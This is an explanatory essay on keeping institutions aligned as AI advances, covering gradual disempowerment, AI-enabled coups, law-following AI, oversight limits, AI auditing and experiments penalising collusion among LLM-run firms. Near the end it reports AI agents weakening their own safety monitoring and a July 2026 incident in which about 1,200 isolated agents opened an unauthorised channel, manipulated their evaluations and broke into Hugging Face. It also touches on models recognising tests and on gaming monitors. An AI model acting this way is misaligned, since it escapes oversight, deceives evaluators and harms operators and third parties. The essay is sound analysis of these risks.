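The loop worked from start to finish for 12 of the 40 certificates, or 30%. Because the sample is so small, the agency's true rate could easily be anywhere from 18% to 45%. The rate was 45% under ordinary conditions and 15% under pressure, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. This suggests that pressure weakens correction but isn't conclusive, so the agency should repeat the drill. Pressure hardly affected how often staff noticed problems. Most of the extra failures came when staff had to report a problem or the board had to act on it, and adding inspectors would do little to fix either step.

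The team should calculate times for all 40 certificates, including those that nobody caught. Staff noticed the twentieth certificate on day 18, so the median time to notice is 18 days. There is no median time to correct, because the agency corrected fewer than half of them. Among the 14 it corrected, the median was 38 days, but publishing that figure alone would repeat the mistake of judging the High-Risk List only by the areas that left it. It is more honest to report that the agency corrected a quarter of the certificates within 45 days and never corrected 65% of them.

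The drill can also be used to estimate how many real faults nobody noticed. Suppose staff found 84 false certificates in the same six months, not counting the planted ones. If they notice 70% of real ones, as they did of the planted ones, there were about 84 / 0.7 = 120, and they missed 36. Because the drill was small, the number missed could be anywhere from about 19 to 70. It would be higher still if real cheats hide their work better than the team did.

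| Measure | Result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Half of planted faults within 18 days | Planted faults may be easier to spot |
| Time to act | A quarter corrected within 45 days, 65% never | Staff may hurry if they suspect a drill |
| Known faults fixed | 50% of serious ones, 97% of minor ones | Managers may relabel serious faults as minor |
| Recurrence | 2 of 14 corrections failed within six months | Some may fail later |
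| Under pressure | 15% corrected for good, compared with 45% | A real attack could be much worse |
| Faults nobody noticed | About 36 | Real faults may differ from planted ones |

The scorecard has no total, because a total would let the agency offset its weakness under pressure by completing more minor recommendations. Each measure should expire after three years unless reviewers the agency did not choose find it still works. If the reviewers replace a measure, the agency should publish the old and new versions side by side for at least a year.

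The drill could become a target, so the team needs to plant new kinds of fault each time. It should also have independent engineers inspect 100 randomly chosen real lifts every year. If staff catch more of the planted certificates each year but the engineers keep finding just as many dangerous lifts, the staff have learned to spot the drill.

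## What advanced AI does to these mechanisms

The drill at the imaginary lift agency tested whether staff would notice false certificates and tell the board. Human staff may be timid or careless, but they can also object, leak or resign, and much of the correction in real institutions has depended on such people. OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision in 2023 by threatening to leave, and employees exposed more American corporate frauds than auditors did. If AI systems take over most of the work that staff do, something else will have to put that pressure on institutions.

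### Why institutions need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system plotting against them and without any sudden jump in what AI can do. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them through deliberate acts, such as voting and boycotts, and also because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
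3. If AI does that work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some harmful conduct, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble spreads between systems. A company that grows richer, for example, can buy more influence over the law.
6. If all the systems drift together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens.

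The second step matters most. Workers receive about 60% of American economic output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs guards who are willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

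The change can happen without anyone intending it, as when a company replaces staff with AI because its rivals have, or young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests the change could begin while people still hold the jobs. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working without AI even if the teams' output no longer reflects the values of the people in them.

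Repairs can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody starves, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it. The government gains power over them just as it stops needing them. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking warning signs, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and limiting what AI may decide or own. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money people forgo by obeying a limit, the more reason they have to evade it. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

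The closest test is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income rather than by taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as evidence that governments listen less to people whose money they don't need, but the research is divided. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over very long periods and found no sign that oil and minerals had made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil from foreign companies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, which is encouraging for countries whose institutions are strong before AI arrives. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as teachers, police officers and soldiers, and a government with capable enough AI might not need its citizens for those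 jobs.

People are protected when they can withhold something others need without facing ruin. Being needed is not enough by itself. Slave plantations needed their workers, but that need didn't protect them. So people with the fewest other sources of power, such as property or courts that will hear them, have the most to lose when their work stops mattering.

### Objections to the argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages. On this view, power becomes concentrated in a few people but stays with humans. The notes estimate that everyone losing power, even though AI does what its makers intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The few dozen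 people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they are few enough to strike a deal.

That seems right about who would lose power first, but it is little comfort to everyone else. A public institution that answers only to fifty shareholders has drifted about as far from its purpose as one that answers to nobody. It is less certain that the owners would stay in charge, because people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. However, English kings lost their powers largely through civil war and revolution, so the loss was obvious at the time.

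The notes also suggest that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond, with AI to help them. Their ability to respond depends on whether they still have leverage when they agree that something is wrong. For example, a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. The same delay also does more harm when events move faster.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. The scenario leaves out the people who would fight back, although new technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. Jedlička expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology does. The objection is a fair criticism of any forecast of a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that the resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why it might not, including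 AI systems that could predict protests and stop them early.

The essay *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the first step, arguing that institutions already serve people badly. It cites Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's 2014 study of 1,779 American policy questions, in which the majority generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organized interests. Later researchers found that rich and middle-income Americans had agreed on about 90% of those questions, so the gap may be narrower than the study suggests. If the essay is right, AI has less good behavior to undo, but the institutions that would have to respond to AI are weaker than Kulveit and colleagues assume.

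### Orders that nobody refuses

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Enough legislators got inside to vote it down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited that vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

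Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that AI could remove this check. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. A leader with AI systems that can do the work of soldiers and officials would need far fewer people, and the systems could be loyal to that leader alone, perhaps secretly.

Suppose an illegal order needs 20 people to carry it out, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing on grounds of conscience. The chance that all of them comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one AI model do the work instead, and the model also has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them comply rises to 90% if the copies all respond alike. This is a common-cause failure, because whatever leads one copy to comply leads the others to comply too.

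The same uniformity could benefit the public, since a model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them in every office at once. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey the law and making this a legal requirement in certain settings. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* defines such agents as ones that refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Government is an obvious candidate for the requirement, because *Law-Following AI* warns that agents without such a design, which it calls "AI henchmen", may follow unlawful orders much more readily than human officials do. An article in Lawfare adds that they would lack a human henchman's fear of punishment.

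The proposal would give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, treats this as its central innovation and examines both the legal precedents and the technical obstacles. Several difficulties stand out:

- **Unclear law.** Yoon maintained that he had acted within his powers, and the court took four months to rule. An agent that waits for a ruling is no use during a coup, while one that decides for itself has taken on some of a judge's power.
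- **Bad law.** A leader who controls the legislature can change the law first. Law-following agents would then enforce it more thoroughly than human officials, some of whom look the other way.
- **Hidden purpose.** A leader can lie to an agent about the facts, or divide a crime into tasks that each look harmless.
- **Retraining.** Whoever can retrain the model can remove the refusal, so somebody outside the leader's control has to approve changes and check which version is running.

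Refusal also seems to conflict with corrigibility, since an AI system that can turn down its overseers' orders is harder to correct. The conflict shrinks if the system is allowed to decline to take part but not to deceive anyone, sabotage the work or resist being switched off. Verifying that a system will keep to these limits under pressure is much harder than setting them, because it may behave differently when it recognises a test.

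### Overseers who cannot follow the work

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government share the unstated assumption that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. To see what happens without this assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligent system with a narrow public role, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty. The system sincerely tries to do its job, and human institutions can suspend it and must renew its mandate regularly. Rost still finds serious failures on four of six criteria, including whether the system's authority is legitimate and whether people can contest its decisions.

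For comparison, central banks publish minutes, their leaders answer legislators' questions, and politicians can eventually replace those leaders. Rost treats these as separate checks, so a bank that explains itself poorly in public may still face tough questioning. But all three depend on overseers who can judge the bank's work. If the overseers can't follow the reasoning at all, the checks fail together, because the overseers learn nothing from what the bank publishes, can't expose a bad answer by asking questions, and don't know when to dismiss anyone.

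Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people can't understand. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes, and its maker kept the workings secret. Disclosure would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help with a system whose reasoning no human could follow even with full access.

Rost chose central banks as an example, and they support only half of the claim, that checks work where overseers can follow the work. Their recent record is a somewhat better test. The British government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2%, and the bank's governor must write a public letter explaining any miss of more than one percentage point. In October 2022 inflation reached 11.1%. People could see that something had gone wrong without understanding monetary theory. The bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head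 of the American central bank, to find out why, and his 2024 review found that some of the bank's main forecasting software was out of date.

So Rost seems to be right about diagnosis and repair, which needed an expert of equal standing, but less right about detection, which needed only a clear target and an honest measurement. Rost accepts that people might judge a superintelligent system by its results, but warns that the system could shape the measurements. Some work can also be checked mechanically. For example, a simple program can confirm each step of a mathematical proof that its users could never have found, but few questions of public policy can be checked this way.

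The episode also suggests that the checks on central banks are less independent than Rost implies, since most outside forecasters had underestimated inflation too. The 2008 financial crisis is a stronger case of checks failing together. Regulators had let large banks use their own models to help set their capital requirements, and rating agencies made similar assumptions about house prices. The regulators were as capable as the bankers, but they relied on the bankers' analysis. If that is enough to make checks fail together, the danger begins long before superintelligence, whenever overseers rely on those they oversee to explain what is happening.

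One objection is that Rost's result is circular, because Rost defines the system as beyond human understanding and then applies criteria that require understanding. Rost replies that the same criteria give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the criteria don't rule out everything, but the conclusion about superintelligence still follows largely from the definition. Rost also considers only one system and concedes that several systems checking one another might do better on some of the criteria.

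The account of how a narrow role would grow is more persuasive. Legislators who see the system perform well give it another task, then another, and a crisis prompts them to approve powers it has already used. Each transfer has proper approval, so none is drift, but together they could leave people little to decide. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* suggests that central banks and expert agencies have already accustomed citizens to deferring in this way.

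### Too much stability

AI could also make an institution almost impossible to change. Regimes have ended because their rulers died, their own people rebelled, foreigners invaded or new technology favoured different values. AI systems don't age, and loyal ones could outnumber any rebels. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AI-run institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue a fixed goal for millions of years. They claim that this is feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it.

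Their institution would store its goals digitally, with error correction and many backups, so the text would never decay. Preserving the AI systems' values would be harder, because the systems have to keep learning about the world, and learning might alter those values. The institution could therefore reset them often to a tested version. Where a job needs long experience, other AI systems could supervise the one doing it and test it repeatedly. They might also check its internal reasoning for doubts about the founding principles. If some line of thought kept changing the systems' values, the institution could forbid it, and in the extreme case stop all progress in philosophy.

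These tools can't easily distinguish a corrupted value from an improved one, because both differ from the original. Suppose five copies of a system vote on every important decision, and each has an independent 10% chance of having drifted. The chance that at least three have drifted is about 0.9%, so the vote filters out nearly all random drift. Now suppose someone has found a sound new moral argument, and each copy has an independent 10% chance of grasping it. The chance that a majority grasps it is also about 0.9%. Letting the copies talk to one another would help the good argument spread, but it would also help a persuasive bad one.

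| Tool | Drift it blocks | Learning it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to an earlier version | Values that experience has corrupted | Values that experience has improved |
| Majority vote | Random changes in a few copies | Insights that few copies have reached |
| Supervision by systems with less context | Harmful acts by a system that has changed | Good decisions that the supervisors can't understand |
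| Tests for doubt | Concealed disloyalty | Honest criticism |
| Forbidden lines of thought | Manipulation | Moral progress |

If the founders of the United States had left behind perfectly loyal copies of their judgement in 1789, those copies would probably have treated votes for women as a fault to correct. The institution would have been worse because it was so good at returning to its reference goal.

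It might be safer to use the same tools to protect a procedure instead of a set of conclusions. For example, Finnveden and colleagues say an institution could preserve the goal that future decisions be made democratically. AI systems with that goal could refuse to help with a coup while letting voters change nearly everything else. The procedure could still contain a mistake, such as in who counts as a voter, so people would need a way to amend it too.

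### AI as an auditor

AI may also make correction much easier. The inspectors in Phoenix checked a sample of 226 veterans, but an AI auditor could compare the appointment records of every patient at the hospital. That would help wherever the evidence is already in the files, but it would have helped less in Gujarat, where someone had to climb up and measure the smoke again.

The best evidence so far comes from software, where people can plant faults and count how many a system finds. In August 2025, in the final of a competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, AI systems found 54 planted security flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and repaired 43 of them. The average cost was about $150 a task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, announced 12 security flaws,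 all found by a company called Aisle using an AI system. Human reviewers had missed some of them for more than twenty years.

AI can also search other AI systems for faults. Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and, in early 2025, asked four teams of people to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. When an AI agent tried the same task later that year, it succeeded in about 13% of attempts, but combining the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%. These results suggest that even a better auditor would need access, which companies can still refuse.

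AI could also improve forecasts, which would help an overseer make up for some of the lag. But forecasts are easiest to test on questions that get clear answers within months, and a board deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive rarely faces such a question.

Most of this evidence concerns noticing problems, which achieves little if the later steps of the correction loop fail. Easy fault-finding can even obstruct those steps. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports in January 2026 after a flood of worthless ones, many written by AI. Fewer than one in twenty of the previous year's reports had described a real flaw. But in 2025 the maintainers also fixed about 50 bugs that a researcher had found with better AI tools and reported carefully. AI helps a board or regulator only if someone filters the reports before they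 arrive.

AI could help with the later steps by lowering the cost *c* in the overseer's decision. A small regulator that could never afford a two-year investigation might do the same work in a week. But AI can't make the regulator willing to act on the findings, and the institution under investigation can use the same tools to hide evidence or draft its defence.

If one company's AI model does an institution's work and another copy of it audits that work, both may miss the same fault, so an overseer should prefer auditing models from different companies. The systems being audited must also be unable to interfere with the auditor. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) relays OpenAI's account of agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

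## Should we understand institutional alignment before building superintelligence?

AI may make institutions easier to audit while leaving people less able to push back against them. Some conclude that we should learn how to keep institutions to their goals before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. On the strong version of this view, developers should stop building more powerful AI until people can do this reliably. A weaker version is that more people should study institutions now, however fast AI develops.

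Many arguments support prioritizing research on institutional alignment without supporting a halt to building superintelligence. A halt would require rival companies and governments to stop development for as long as the research takes, while the case for prioritizing the research requires only that some money and researchers would do more good in this field than where they are now.

Few people explicitly argue for waiting. *Alignment is not all you need* comes close, arguing that races between developers, the concentration of power and people's loss of economic leverage all "need solutions before advanced AI arrives". But someone could accept that and try to speed up the solutions instead of delaying the AI. Raymond Douglas, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues for prioritizing society's reasoning and coordination in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*,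 suggesting that improving them might matter even more than technical alignment (making AI systems do what their operators intend).

### Whoever directs the AI can drift

If engineers completely solved technical alignment, every AI system would do what its operator wanted. The operator would usually be a company, an army or a ministry, which can drift from its goals like any other institution. Casper argues in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* that alignment would be enough for safety only if the combined effects of many systems caused no catastrophe and the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible. Casper doubts both. Unless one group monopolises powerful AI, it will spread, and some of the people who acquire it will be reckless or malicious. A safe method would not protect the public from developers who chose not to use it.

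Casper compares AI with nuclear weapons, which reliably do what their owners want but still endanger us because of the institutions that control them. But the comparison understates how much the technology itself matters. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge that the alarm was false. A better sensor would have made the world safer, even without any change in Soviet institutions.

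In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from economics. An AI system can be misaligned because its objective is wrong, because people can't check what it is doing, or because it serves some people at the expense of others. Fixing one of these faults doesn't fix the others. For example, tenants could have good reason to object to a rent-setting program run by a landlords' association, even if it worked as intended and published all its calculations. Better software can't settle whose interests should count, so LaCroix thinks people have to manage alignment through institutions where the people affected can contest decisions.

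Obedient AI could make a bad institution worse. *Reverse alignment* summarises an argument by the economist Glen Weyl and others that advanced, aligned AI would probably lead to worse outcomes if combined with the wrong institutions. For example, a ministry that wants to silence its critics can do more harm with software that follows instructions than with software that often fails.

### An existing case of steering something more capable

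Institutions are our main example of people steering something more capable than any one person. No single person could build an airliner, but companies do, and customers, courts and regulators keep those companies more or less under control.

Douglas points out that several problems in AI safety have institutional counterparts. Researchers worry about how to oversee systems whose work they can't fully check, and about parts of a system that acquire goals of their own. Legislators can't fully check a central bank's work either, and the Tennessee Valley Authority's farm staff took on goals the agency never set. Douglas thinks we may face a "civilizational alignment problem" that is difficult in similar ways to AI alignment, and that solving it may require basic advances in understanding what it means for values to steer an institution. Coordination alone isn't enough, because a dictator could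 coordinate a society perfectly without keeping it tied to what is good, which is the harder part.

### Safety as work that never ends

Casper objects to the idea that humanity will either solve AI safety by some critical date or fail, and expects an unglamorous, endless struggle. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, also doubts that any master plan will work, partly because expert advice keeps changing. Two or three years earlier, safety researchers had favoured including alignment research in training data so that models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that it should be left out, because it can teach models to evade safeguards. If a law had required the older practice, it might now be doing harm.

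Watney, who heads public policy at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, therefore wants institutions that judge well under uncertainty, have the staff and legal power to act, and keep mistakes fixable. Watney's proposals include a body to investigate AI accidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, and about $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assesses AI for the US government. Watney also suggests chartering two or three organisations to pursue the same mission in different ways, an idea similar to Landau's case for overlap.

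The title of Watney's essay comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that only such a sequence of decisions could protect people from technologies like nuclear weapons. The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging, because governments took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban tests in the atmosphere, and Watney expects AI to leave much less time.

This is a good argument for prioritizing work on institutions, but it undermines the case for waiting until that work is done. If keeping institutions on course is a task that never ends, development could never resume. When a commenter objected that a society can always improve its judgement, Douglas agreed, and said the feasible goal was a tipping point past which people can keep solving problems as they arise. Advocates of waiting would need a similarly limited condition for resuming development, such as proof that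 a regulator can detect and stop a dangerous training run.

### The Federal Reserve comparison

One reply to Douglas is that institutions already behave far better than an AI of equal power would. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, pursues maximum employment and stable prices within legal and ethical limits. It makes mistakes, but not ones that destroy the world. If someone built an AI that could replace the Federal Reserve and behaved equally well, people would say its builders had solved alignment.

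The commenter had misread Douglas as claiming that institutions are harder to align than AI, but neither of them was sure which is harder. The comparison still matters for setting priorities, because it suggests that people manage institutions tolerably well and should worry more about AI. A contributor to *Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non-AI agents* argues that institutions are less dangerous because they tend to be weak when they act against interests their stakeholders share.

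However, institutions have that weakness because they need people. If AI systems did all the work of the Federal Reserve's staff, the bank's good record would be weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards. The comparison is fair for institutions made of people, but superintelligence might produce institutions that need hardly any people.

Douglas argues that replacing the Federal Reserve with an aligned AI would only move the problem elsewhere, because the AI has to be aligned to something. If it serves an institution, somebody has to keep that institution pursuing its goals. If it serves some combination of everyone's preferences, somebody has to decide how to combine them, which is a different hard problem.

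Douglas's reply shows that technical alignment would not be sufficient. But technical alignment could still make the problem easier by moving it. A legislature that could change an AI system's instructions in a day would have less to do than one that had to win over thousands of officials, provided that the legislature itself had not drifted from its goals.

### Which is easier to inspect and change

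The same commenter listed several reasons why institutions might nevertheless be harder to align than AI. *What other problems would a successful AI safety algorithm* similarly suggests that AI may be easier to align because people can see and control its building blocks, and that technical work may even have to come first. The table lists the main differences and some complications.

| | Institutions | AI systems |
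|---|---|---|
| Looking inside | Staff can explain themselves, but nobody can read their minds | Engineers can record every internal step but understand only part of it |
| Testing | Nobody can copy a ministry and test the copy | Engineers can test thousands of copies, though a system may recognise a test |
| Changing behavior | New rules and staff work slowly and unpredictably | Retraining can change every copy at once, sometimes in unintended ways |
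| Starting point | Powerful institutions already exist and can resist reform | Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so designers have more freedom but less experience |
| Need for people | Workers can refuse to cooperate | A system may need very few workers |

The search for the hidden objective in Anthropic's model showed that the advantages of AI in the top three rows are real. But they belong to whoever controls the system, usually the company that built it. Outsiders can use them only if the company gives them access or a law forces it to, so the technical advantage depends on institutions.

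### Whether abler systems would solve the problem

A commenter replying to Casper thinks that people could solve most coordination problems by being smarter. The commenter expects today's institutional difficulties to change completely once people can control powerful AI, and humanity to hand over to much more capable successors within a few decades. If so, research on present institutions could become obsolete before it is much use.

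That seems right for some problems. Two countries that both want a treaty but can't verify it may only need better sensors or a more cleverly worded treaty. It is less convincing where one side gains from the other's loss, because intelligence helps a price-fixing cartel as well as its customers. Another commenter asked Douglas why better coordination wouldn't produce a few well-organised factions fighting each other.

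AI agents have already coordinated against their operator's wishes, harming both the operator, OpenAI, and another company, Hugging Face. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes the July 2026 incident that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant about 1,200 agents to work in isolation during internal security tests. The agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work, which let them do things that isolated agents probably could not have done. They also organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 of them took part in the break-in.

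The internet is a milder warning. One of Douglas's commenters argued that someone in 1980 would have expected it to greatly improve coordination, but that it made things both better and worse. Douglas expects current AI models to do the same by default, but hopes people will steer them better. The heads of leading AI companies are somewhat worried about causing extinction, and power over AI is still concentrated among a few people.

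### Whether anyone can wait

If one company stops alone, its rivals can continue without it, which was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause commitment. The commenter who expects a handover within decades sees only a small chance that humanity will slow AI drastically for centuries. Douglas acknowledges that some people would rather accept a substantial risk from misaligned AI than wait and miss medical advances that might save them or their families.

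This is a serious problem for the case for waiting, though it doesn't count against studying institutions now. The case for waiting is also partly circular, because only institutions that can hold rivals to an agreement could enforce a delay, and the purpose of the delay is to learn how to build such institutions. It is only partly circular because a treaty limiting large training runs would need inspectors and penalties but not a general theory of institutions. People would still have to get those inspections and penalties working before they could delay superintelligence to learn the rest.

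Speed is a problem for the weaker claim too. Douglas concedes that the plan fails if AI improves very quickly, because useful coordination tools would arrive too late or reach too few people. Douglas thinks it might work under current trends, since people could be getting much more from the models they already have.

### Rules and penalties for AI agents

If institutions are a useful guide to steering AI, methods that work on people should work on AI agents too. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing groups of agents from outside, without relying on the values each agent has learned. Published rules list the statuses an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and what moves it from one to another. A program called the Oracle checks public records for violations, another called the Controller applies the penalty, and a permanent log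 records each step.

The design uses Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom's distinction between a norm, which is an instruction about what to do, and a rule, which also includes a consequence for not doing it. By this definition, a written instruction to an AI model is only a norm. Pierucci and colleagues rely entirely on formal penalties because AI agents may lack the moral commitments and concern for reputation that help make people comply. As with random checks on auditors, the less often the Oracle catches collusion, the larger the penalty has to be.

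Pierucci and colleagues claim that rules are much easier to verify than agents. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs that might misbehave together, whereas one set of rules needs to be checked only once, and each new agent adds only to the monitoring. This is too optimistic, because whether a penalty is large enough depends on how much agents can gain by breaking the rules and how well they can hide it, and both may change as agents become more numerous or more capable. Their proof that penalties work also covers only an agent that breaks the rules alone, not the groups of agents they are worried about.

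### The collusion experiment

Many of the same researchers tested the idea in a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Each simulated market had two products and two firms, which language models ran to maximise profit. Every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The models couldn't talk to each other, but they saw the results of up to 30 past rounds and kept notes. They could still collude by dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on a different product.

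The researchers used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in six pairings, three of them between copies of the same model. Each pairing played 15 times under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition. The first condition had no rules against collusion, and the second had a written ban in the models' instructions. In the third, the Oracle and Controller could issue warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, then a suspension. Firms that returned to competition could earn credits towards reducing their penalties.

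The collusion score, which runs from 0 to 4, measures how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than economic theory predicts for competing firms.

| | No rules | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (score of 4) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

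Penalties lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The threat of punishment was seldom enough by itself, since the Controller had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. These results fit the evidence from Gujarat, where written rules also did little by themselves.

The main weakness is that the researchers' score measured the same two things the Oracle looked for, specialisation and market dominance. A firm that only learned to avoid the Oracle would also have got a better score. For example, two firms could each make less of both products. Prices would rise and customers would lose, but neither product would have a dominant seller. The score also didn't measure whether firms moved in step, though the Oracle watched for this. Fines probably account for some of the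 16% fall in total profit, so the fall doesn't by itself show real competition. Data on what customers paid would have been a better test.

Firms under the penalty system also received a notice of their current standing every round, while the written ban never changed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the feedback. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds and that a two-firm market omits a lot. The fines worked on models instructed to maximise profit, but OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were seeking information about their evaluation, so a fine might have had no effect on them.

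Törnberg warns against assuming that lessons from human institutions will apply to AI agents. A person who loses a good reputation has to bear the consequences, but an operator can replace a suspended agent with a fresh copy. Törnberg would therefore hold the people or organisations that run the agents accountable.

Törnberg draws seven principles from research on human institutions, including independent judgement, decisions that others can contest, and human control over goals. To test them, researchers would put identical groups of agents under different rules and compare the results. One possible setting is MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that implements five of the principles. These are still proposals, and Törnberg presents the journal as an illustration. But the method would have a great advantage over studying human institutions, because nobody can rerun a country's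 history under another constitution. Researchers could run the experiments with today's agents, so the experiments are no reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

### Institutions inside a single AI system

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) applies the same idea within one system. Five parts, responsible for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, compete for computing power. Suppose the system invents a plausible answer because that takes less work than finding the true one. The knowledge part detects a conflict with its stored facts, and the parts that produced the invention lose resources in later rounds. Honesty then becomes the better strategy, and the system needs less correction from outside.

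People would still decide which parts exist, set how strongly each restrains the others, and watch for warning signs, such as the rules part losing nearly all its resources. Chai thinks designers should aim for a system that people can correct, since no design will be right from the start. In such a system, people can see the internal balance and detect when it shifts, and the system responds when they adjust it.

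Chai's paper makes an argument but reports no experiment. The mechanism catches a fabrication only if it conflicts with something the system has stored, so a lie that fits the stored facts would pass, as would a true answer based on a false one. Chai admits that the parts might settle on bland answers that no other part would reject, that designers would still have to choose the values, and that human oversight would have to be permanent.

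### Aligning AI and institutions together

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues for aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. It argues that people's values get lost as they pass up through institutions. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, a recommendation program measures engagement, the company counts daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each measure is a proxy for the step before it, so a program that perfectly serves the company can still fail the user.

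Edelman and colleagues blame the ways institutions record values. Data on people's choices can't distinguish a value from an addiction. Written principles leave too much open. For example, an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle what to do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. They propose "thick models of value", which would record what people care about, why, and how their values relate to each other.

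Their main example is an earlier study in which an AI interviewer asked Americans how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people began by citing the Bible, but on reflection said they cared about things like whether she could talk to a trusted mentor. Participants then judged which values were wiser in that situation. In a representative sample, 89% thought both the process and the outcome were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

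That evidence is encouraging about how to write a reference goal, but it doesn't show that any institution would follow one. The more ambitious proposals include AI intermediaries that would bargain on behalf of large groups of consumers and pay companies according to how much their customers flourish. This would require a measure of flourishing, and companies would have a reason to game that measure. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

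| Work | What it has shown | What it only proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Pierucci and colleagues; Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Penalties reduced market division between two simulated firms | The same for larger groups, abler agents and other settings |
| Törnberg | Nothing experimental yet | Seven principles and a way to test them |
| Chai | Nothing experimental yet | Competing parts that make misconduct expensive within one system |
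| Edelman and colleagues | People found one way of choosing values fair | Companies, markets and governments that act on those values |

### How much priority

Another of Casper's commenters agrees that institutions matter but objects to treating technical alignment as a rival. The commenter compares the problem to dangerous viruses, where some people should invent safer laboratories while others persuade scientists to use them. Casper replies that we are probably good enough at alignment already, and that further progress brings powerful AI sooner and makes misuse more dangerous. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 makes his first claim hard to believe.

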